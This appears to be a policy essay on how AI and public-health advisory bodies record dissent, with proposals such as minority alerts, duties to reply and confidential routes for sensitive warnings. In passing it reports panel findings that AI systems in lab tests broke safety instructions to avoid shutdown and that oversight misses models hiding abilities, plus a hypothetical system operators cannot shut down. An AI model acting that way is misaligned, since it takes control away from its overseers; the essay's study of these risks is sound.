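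The procedures also require the report to state where and why outside experts disagree. A warning can therefore appear even if no nominee shares it, as long as the chair thinks the outside debate is worth describing. A description of the disagreement is probably more useful to a minister than a dissenter's name, because it should tell her what the argument is about.

When one person decides, the wording depends heavily on that person's views. Bengio has warned publicly about AI systems that people cannot control, so under him a nominee who asks for a footnote may well be someone who finds the text too alarming. A less worried chair would have the same power to make the text less alarming. But everyone knows who made the decision, which is often hard to establish when a committee drafts by consensus.

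The 2024 procedures cover only the two versions of the first report and call for a review before any later ones, so on their own they guarantee nothing to a nominee who objected to the second report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the second report was published on 3 February and involved more than 100 expert authors and nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. A lack of dissenting footnotes would not show that they had all agreed with the first draft, because a nominee whose objection led to a change would not need a footnote.

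### The UN panel writes its own rules

The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel in August 2025 and appointed the 40 members the following February, from a list the Secretary-General had recommended. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people had applied. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the negotiations over the UN's AI panel, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles for it. They instead passed a vague resolution and left the panel's members to work out their own procedures. A member's right to dissent therefore depends on what she and her colleagues agree. On the climate panel, by contrast, member governments decide the procedures and approve the summaries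 for policymakers.

At a General Assembly briefing on 19 June 2026, recorded in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary* (2026), the EU's representative asked how the panel settled real scientific disagreements and how its report would reflect them. Britain's representative asked a similar question. Ressa replied that any member could challenge wording, add evidence or register that they could not support a sentence, and that such dissent "stays visible".

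The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel's first report, describes the panel's mandate as documenting scientific "consensus and disagreements". But its disclaimer states that the contents represent "a broad consensus among its members" and that nobody is expected to endorse every point. It does not specify which points some members rejected or how many did so.

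Ressa may have meant that dissent was visible inside the panel. Bengio told the Assembly that the members had split into seven working groups and could all read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A member could therefore have found out who objected to a paragraph and why, but a government official can't learn this from the published report.

The panel had little time. The members first met in March, spent three days together in Madrid in April and held more than 60 virtual meetings. Ressa said they wrote the report in about a month and a half. Forty people who had never worked together could easily have spent that long deciding how to describe their disagreements, so the omission is easier to excuse in a preliminary report than it would be in the full report due in 2027.

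### A floor of concern

Ressa told the Assembly that when 40 scientists have to agree, "you build toward the center", and that governments would get "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". At the launch on 1 July, she called the report the minimum that all members agreed on, according to a United Nations transcript.

That warning helps readers, but it does not quite fit the disclaimer that members need not endorse every point, because some sentences may go further than some members would. An official can't tell whether all 40 members support a particular sentence or only 25 do. She also can't tell how far above the floor the most worried members are, which she would need to know to judge a minority warning.

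The report's baseline warning is fairly strong. It concludes that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Current oversight cannot reliably detect a model that is hiding its abilities or intentions, and the members expect the risk of losing control to grow as people let AI systems act more independently. They write that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

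The panel is more certain about the misuse of AI for cyber attacks than for biological ones. It reports that Mythos, an Anthropic model, found many unknown flaws in widely used software, including one that had survived for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Attackers could use the same ability. Studies suggest that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but the panel lists the size of that risk among the questions it cannot yet answer with confidence.

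The General Assembly's resolution limits the panel to non-military matters, so its report leaves out military AI and any chemical or biological misuse that falls in the military domain. A member's warning about a government's weapons programme would have been ruled outside the panel's remit, however strong the evidence.

The report describes some outside disagreements well. Its section on the economy gives forecasts that differ by a factor of ten or more, and a footnote explains that experts mostly disagree about how labour markets will absorb AI, not about whether AI will advance. The report gives no comparable range for loss of control, so readers learn that the risk is growing but not whether the members think it is closer to one in a thousand or one in ten.

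Bengio's remarks suggest what the report left out by keeping to the middle ground. He told the Assembly that it dealt with recursive self-improvement only "very briefly" and that the subject deserved more. At the launch he spent several minutes on it, saying that some researchers expected progress to level off, that others expected it to continue exponentially, and that he did not know who was right. But he thought rapid self-improvement plausible, and warned that "we're not ready". Journalists heard this because he is a co-chair, and a member with a different fear, or one who thought this fear overblown, would have had a much smaller audience.

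### What the critics say

A week after the panel's report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, accused the panel of smoothing over its disagreements. They argued that 40 experts from different disciplines and regions are bound to disagree, and that a scientific panel is valuable because it can show where. Virginia Dignum was reportedly one of the two academics who wanted the long-term concerns out of the EU guidelines in 2019. Someone can consistently want a weak claim left out of a text and still want disagreements shown, but the 2019 passage on long-term concerns would have been a good place to show that experts disagreed.

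The critics' complaint about hidden disagreement is their strongest, because the panel's own description of its mandate supports it. Their case on catastrophic risk is weaker. They write that the report emphasizes the most advanced AI and catastrophe, gives existing harms and inequalities "much thinner treatment", and so reflects the research interests of some prominent members. Yet only one of the seven chapters of detailed findings covers security, and it also covers the environment. Others cover jobs, human rights, child safety and the languages that AI serves badly. Their narrower point, that the panel never explains how it ranked its topics, is fair. Bengio said only that the members had chosen the themes they thought most pressing for policy.

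They also noticed that the report warns about companies testing their own models but relies heavily on evidence from those companies and people close to them. The panel could reply that outsiders often have no access to the systems, as it complains itself. But this would be a reason to mark such evidence clearly, since members who distrust it might reach different conclusions from those who accept it.

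Critics also worry about the secretariat, which the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates. Tucker and colleagues object that this office has its own policy aims. Oweke writes that governments had not wanted to give it the job and had meant the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help. Before these criticisms appeared, the UN had published a statement that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings need no UN approval. According to the report, its three editing and drafting assistants, from the United Nations University, answer to the panel on content. These are sensible protections, and the critics offer no example of interference. As in Norway, however, only people who had seen successive drafts would know whether a secretary had changed anything important.

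The UN says members must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, while the critics complain that the report contains no such declarations. Both can be true if members disclose their interests to the UN but the UN does not publish them. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies, which the EU panel's rules would not allow. Excluding them would make the panel look more independent but deprive it of people who know from the inside how companies build AI systems.

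### The same warning from several panels

All of these bodies have now taken loss of control seriously, but their agreement is partly the same judgment repeated, which a minister might mistake for independent confirmation. Bengio chairs the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. Ressa told the Assembly that the UN panel had relied on the safety report's synthesis of AI's impacts and risks, and the UN report repeatedly cites the safety report, including on AI behaviour that departs from human goals.

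The overlap in membership is otherwise small. Bengio is the only person on both the EU and UN panels, and the UN panel includes people with different interests, such as the ethicist Mark Coeckelbergh, a former member of the EU's expert group. The shared literature is probably the bigger problem. If the safety report misjudged a risk, the UN panel could easily have repeated the mistake even without Bengio as a member.

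Unlike the others, the EU panel can ask officials to obtain documents that AI companies have not published. The answers from OpenAI and Anthropic could show that the recent incidents were more serious than outsiders thought, or less. A minister would learn more from either result than from another panel's reading of the same studies.

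## Which rules help a warning reach the decision-maker, and what they cost

A few simple rules could protect minority warnings, but hardly anyone has tested them on advisory councils. Most of the evidence comes from bodies that do a somewhat different job, such as approving drugs or setting interest rates.

Britain's experience before Covid-19 shows what can happen without such rules. In a July 2024 report on how well the country had prepared, the public inquiry into the pandemic, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, found that the government's advisory groups lacked "sufficient freedom and autonomy" to voice dissent, according to a passage quoted by The Independent.

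In *Module 1*, Hallett (2024) traces much of this to how officials set the agenda. The health department commissioned most of what its committee on new respiratory viruses discussed. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on the committee, said tasks from ministers and officials had "filled" the agendas, so members had no time to consider viruses other than influenza. The right to choose its own subjects is therefore of little use to a council unless it also has time to discuss them.

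Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, suggested that advisers spend about 80 percent of their time on the government's questions and 20 percent on their own. Jonathan Van-Tam, a former chair of the virus committee, thought a committee should keep to its brief. Van-Tam's approach gets officials answers to what they asked, but Britain had more or less tried it and had prepared for little besides a flu pandemic. Whitty's split would leave about a fifth less time for the government's questions, which seems a small loss.

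Hallett concludes that either nobody had thought about the neglected dangers or nobody could get enough others to act on them. Her evidence doesn't show that anyone suppressed a minority warning. Many witnesses blamed groupthink, though two rejected that explanation. If no adviser was worried, a rule protecting dissenters would have made no difference.

### Terms, secretariats and private estimates

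A member who wants the minister to reappoint her has a reason to be agreeable. A single long term without renewal removes that reason. If fifteen members each serve six years and their terms end at different times, two or three seats fall vacant each year, and a new minister needs more than three years to appoint a majority. This protection fails if the minister can dismiss members early, as the American health secretary did with his vaccine committee in 2025. There is little direct evidence that fixed terms help warnings get through. NASA's safety panel gave its strongest warning after the agency had limited members' terms, but that is one case with several possible explanations. Fixed terms also make it harder to remove bad members early, and they force good members to leave when their terms end.

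Some Norwegian commission members found that secretaries had rewritten their text. Their recollections show that this happens, but not how often. An outside secretariat would address their complaint, but its staff would cost money and know less about the ministry's work. It would be cheaper to keep the ministry's staff and require them to send members a marked-up copy of every draft. A secretary could still delete a warning, but the member who gave it would probably notice.

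The evidence is better for private estimates. Before the first discussion, each member would write down how likely they think the catastrophe is and why. Unanimous votes became much less common when the US drug regulator, the FDA, made its advisers vote simultaneously, and laboratory groups that begin divided tend to make better decisions. Writing down the estimates takes perhaps ten minutes. The main risk is that an early estimate leaks and becomes a headline.

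### An alert that a minority can send

The EU's AI panel can send a formal alert only if a majority of its members support it. With a lower threshold, the panel would catch more real dangers but also raise more false alarms. Suppose one in 100 AI systems is dangerous and a council has fifteen members who judge independently. Each member has a 40 percent chance of being alarmed by a dangerous system and a 10 percent chance of being alarmed by a harmless one.

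| Members needed | Chance of an alert if the system is dangerous | Chance of an alert if it is harmless | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 18% | 5% |
| 5 | 78% | 1.3% | 38% |
| 8 (a majority) | 21% | Under 0.01% | 98% |

In the table's invented figures, nearly every alert is correct under a majority rule, but the council misses about four dangerous systems in five. A three-member rule misses very few, but 19 in 20 of its alerts are false. Real council members read the same studies, so their mistakes would tend to coincide, making a majority alert less reliable than it is in the table.

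One correct alert in 20 would be an excellent rate if each alert led to a two-week check, but a terrible one if each took a product off the market. A small minority should therefore be able to demand an investigation and an answer, but not a ban.

A minister who receives a false alarm every month may stop reading the alerts, much as people seem to respond less to tornado warnings after many false ones. The government could let each member sign only two alerts a year, which would limit a council of fifteen to ten alerts if three members sign each one. But a member who had signed two would have to stay silent about a third danger that year.

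### A right to publish, and whose right it is

If the law guarantees space for a minority opinion, as it does for the European Food Safety Authority's panels, dissenters don't have to negotiate with their colleagues for it. Britain's committee on internal radiation, by contrast, spent three months negotiating over a dissenting statement and then left it out.

The guarantee of publication will attract some dissenters who mainly want attention. A length limit, a deadline before publication and a requirement to answer the majority's main objection would discourage some of them. Other dissenters will be sincere and persistent but wrong, and the council will have to print their opinions next to its own reply. The council can still keep its transcripts private, since publishing the Federal Reserve's transcripts seems to have made its officials less candid.

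An Oxford proposal for the UN's AI panel would make it easier for a state to record dissent than for industry or civil society. While governments were still negotiating the panel, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested that a committee of 15 to 20 experts write an annual report and a council of 40 member states approve it. Any single state could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the experts' wording would take two-thirds of the council, or 27 states. Separate councils for industry and civil society could add footnotes if their members agreed unanimously.

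The experts would have no right to add footnotes. They would settle the report by consensus and follow a norm of including "all credible positions". A worried expert could therefore get her position included only if her colleagues accepted it as credible, which they may dispute. A government that found the report too alarming, however, could object without anyone's agreement. It makes sense to give states this right, because they are less likely to delay a report if they can register an objection. But the scientists need similar protection, and letting any two of them add a footnote would provide it.

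Another part of the plan might help them more. Morse and colleagues wanted four specialist working groups to publish draft reports, then final versions after consulting the expert committee. Outsiders could compare the two and see whether a warning had been weakened. The UN chose a different structure, with 40 individual experts and no council of states to approve their text.

### A duty to reply

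A deadline can make a government respond to recommendations, but the response may still lack detail. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry gave the UK government and the three devolved governments six months to respond, and the UK government met the deadline just in time, in January 2025. In the inquiry's *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), the chair then complained of "too little detail" on many of the recommendations. The minister promised an update in the summer in the Cabinet Office's *CDL letter to Baroness Hallett* (2025), dated 4 April.

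Hallett had recommended an independent body, established by law, to advise on emergencies and assess the country's preparations. In January the government said it would spend more time on "the appropriate solution". In its June update, the UK government (2025) said plainly that it didn't consider a new statutory body necessary. Instead, panels of experts, with chairs from outside government, would examine the plans for each major risk. The government promised to publish their conclusions with an account of what it had done in response, subject to security classification.

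The deadline led to a reply, but it took another letter to get a direct answer. The chair of a national inquiry can insist on a direct answer much more easily than three dissenting council members can. A rule requiring the government to reply should therefore also give the dissenters the right to state publicly whether it has answered them.

The UK government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry Implementation Dashboard User Guide* describes two labels for recommendations, "open" for those on which work is under way and "closed" for those the government has fully carried out. Neither label fits a recommendation that the government has rejected, which makes its replies harder to track.

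### A team paid to disagree

Hallett also recommended "red teams", groups from outside government that look for flaws in a plan and in the advice behind it. They should include both specialists and people who know little about the subject but are good at critical thinking. Britain's defence ministry has published guidance on red teams since 2010.

Witnesses liked the idea of red teams, but Britain had already tried something similar. Expert groups that somewhat resembled red teams, and that some official documents called "challenge groups", had worked on the national risk assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019, yet Britain still prepared almost entirely for influenza. At least one of the groups had little say in what it examined, so red teams can be limited by narrow questions just as councils are. A red team may find a flaw that no council member has noticed, but it can't replace a worried member,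 because Charlan Nemeth's experiments suggest that people take assigned critics less seriously than sincere ones.

The UK government agreed that red teams are effective, although Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* called ministers "non-committal" about bringing in outsiders. The government planned a pilot for autumn 2025 and a wider service by autumn 2026, which the Cabinet Office and other departments could use "on a case by case basis". But a department that is sure of its plan most needs a challenge and is the least likely to ask for one. Scottish ministers had meant to scope the use of red teams by July 2025, but according to the Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026), they were still working with the UK government to develop the capacity the following January.

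### How the American nuclear regulator handles dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already guarantees a written answer to even a single dissenter on its staff, though the procedure doesn't cover outside advisers. An employee who objects to a draft can file a "non-concurrence". The NRC form records her concerns, her supervisor's comments, and the agency's evaluation and final position. The objection can then go with the draft to the managers who approve it. If the agency has already settled its position, she can file a "differing professional opinion". Under the NRC directive on these opinions, she also keeps her right to take safety concerns to the inspector general or Congress.

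The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* found the procedure valuable and generally in line with its purpose. But in a survey described in Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), three quarters of the participants reported poor performance reviews after objecting, and only 32 percent said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. These were the employees' own accounts, and some of the poor reviews may have had other causes.

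The NRC's own later study, released with its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), concluded that a belief in reprisals may stop employees from raising concerns, but that the data didn't conclusively show reprisals to be pervasive. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* notes that everyone who answered one question in 2016 reported a negative consequence, but adds that this establishes only that at least one person did.

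In *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal NRC review, Harrison (2018) sorted more than 400 concerns about the procedure. Dissenters mostly doubted that it was effective, while the managers who decided their cases mostly worried about its efficiency. Both groups could easily be right. The people he interviewed broadly agreed that the agency would keep the procedure even if it never changed a decision, because staff should have a formal way to be heard. That is a decent reason to keep it, but it doesn't show whether the procedure has made any reactor safer.

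The procedure has been slow. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), a non-concurrence used to take 59 business days, and the agency now aims for 11 to 15. The target for differing professional opinions was 135 business days, which the agency sometimes missed, and is now 11 to 21. The first two trials, both non-concurrences, averaged 7.5 business days. Staff use the two routes about ten times a year at most, so even the old delays affected few of the agency's thousands of decisions.

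Reviewers will work on a dissent full-time instead of fitting it around their usual jobs, which seems a harmless way to save time. A new screening tool is riskier. It ranks dissents by their importance to safety, and the more important ones get more resources, but the dissenter and the agency often disagree about exactly that importance.

Outside advisers don't depend on the ministry for their salaries, so they have less to fear than NRC staff, though they may still want the ministry to reappoint them.

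### A hypothetical AI council

A hypothetical council of fifteen advises a government on AI. A ministry asks it how to introduce an AI system that would run the government's computer networks by directing thousands of smaller AI agents. Three members fear that operators couldn't shut the system down once other services depended on it. They put the chance of a serious loss of control within five years at 5 percent, while the other twelve put it at 0.1 percent.

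First, suppose the ministry runs the secretariat and the council works by consensus. The ministry has asked how to introduce the system, not whether to, so the chair allows twenty minutes for the warning. The minutes record that "some members raised questions about resilience", and the draft report calls for "appropriate human oversight". The three propose a paragraph on how a shutdown could fail. Several colleagues find it sensational, and with a week left the chair offers instead to add that oversight should be "kept under review". The three accept because they have spent months on the rest of the report, which they think is good. The minister reads that her council unanimously supports the system.

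Now suppose any three members can send an alert and the minister must publish a reply within 30 days. The three write two pages explaining how a shutdown could fail and giving both estimates. They ask for a six-week, £2 million trial in which operators try to shut the system down while it is busy. The other twelve attach a page explaining why they think the existing backups are enough. The minister asks her officials whether anyone has tried a shutdown, learns that nobody has, and orders the trial.

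She can do this even if she thinks the three are probably wrong. If she gives them a one in ten chance of being right, her own estimate is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or about 0.6%. If a loss of control would cost £10 billion, the expected loss is about £60 million. A trial with a one in ten chance of preventing that loss would be worth about £6 million, three times its price. She should also count the cost of starting six weeks late.

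The trial might go perfectly, or the decision-maker might refuse to hold it. Refusing would be a reasonable reply if, for example, another country had already run a similar trial. But the officials who wanted the system will probably draft her reply, and they may write only that the government takes safety very seriously. In that case, the duty to reply would achieve little unless the three dissenting experts could say publicly that nobody had answered them.

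### When the details are dangerous

Suppose instead that the three are worried about misuse because they have found that a publicly available AI model can get a moderately skilled biologist past a particular obstacle to making a dangerous virus. Publishing their reasons would reveal the method, but nobody could judge whether they are right without those reasons. Under the first set of rules, the report would probably state only that misuse "merits attention", and the secretariat could cite the risk of revealing the method as a good reason for being vague.

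Warnings that contain sensitive details need a confidential route. The full alert should go to the minister and a few people with security clearance, including at least one scientist outside the ministry who can check the claim. In 2012 the American biosecurity board had to accept an intelligence assessment without seeing the evidence behind it. The details must also reach whoever can fix the problem, such as the company that makes an AI model. The board planned to share the withheld parts of the bird flu papers with people who needed them, but the plan failed because nobody could build the system quickly. A government should therefore set up its route before the first alert arrives.

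Secrecy also makes it easy to suppress a warning, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with the letter about the Fermi reactor. A public register could list each use of the confidential route, its date, the number of members who signed, the broad type of danger and whether the minister had replied. Parliament could then at least ask why a warning had gone unanswered for six months.

The NRC set a routine precedent when it released its study of reprisals. It blacked out some survey results because so few dissenters had taken part that readers might have identified them. On the cover form, the NRC listed the legal exemptions it had used, explained the deletions, named the responsible official and gave the requester 90 days to appeal.

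The grounds for secrecy need to be narrow. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* recommends that governments routinely publish expert advice during an emergency unless there are good reasons not to, such as national security or personal safety. The UK government (2026) replied that publication could sometimes cause harm, and that the government of the day should weigh the risks against factors including "public opinion". The government is right that publishing some advice could do harm, but concern for public opinion could justify hiding almost any embarrassing warning. Someone outside the ministry should have to confirm that the details are dangerous and set a date to review them.

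Even the register could reveal too much. If a company releases a model on Monday and an entry for "biological misuse" appears on Thursday, people will guess which model the warning is about. Delaying each entry by a few months would reduce this problem, as long as the ministry couldn't extend the delay indefinitely.

### Whether ministers would stop asking

The most serious drawback is that ministers may avoid councils that can embarrass them. Governments can consult less even without new rules. The FDA, which has no strict duty to explain itself, already consults its committees on far fewer new drugs than it once did. Rules that make advice slower and more public would give governments another reason to consult less.

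One remedy is to make some consultations compulsory. Congress did this for the reactor safeguards committee in 1957, so the Atomic Energy Commission could no longer avoid its advice by not asking. A similar law could require a government to consult its AI council before giving an AI system control of essential services. The requirement would add delay even when nobody was worried, and it would give ministers a stronger motive to appoint agreeable members. It would therefore work best if members also had fixed terms.

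Speed matters more once a crisis has begun. Whitty told the Covid inquiry that it would be unhelpful to give ministers several competing scientific views "in the heat of an emergency". Hallett accepted that this may be true, but replied that preparation is meant to let ministers examine the options beforehand. Alerts and minority opinions therefore best suit the years before a disaster, when a month's delay usually does little harm.

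Even without a law, ministers can require officials to tell them about disagreements. Jeremy Hunt, a former foreign secretary, told the inquiry that his predecessor William Hague had instructed officials to tell him about any disagreement. Such an instruction takes almost no effort to give, but the next minister can drop it.
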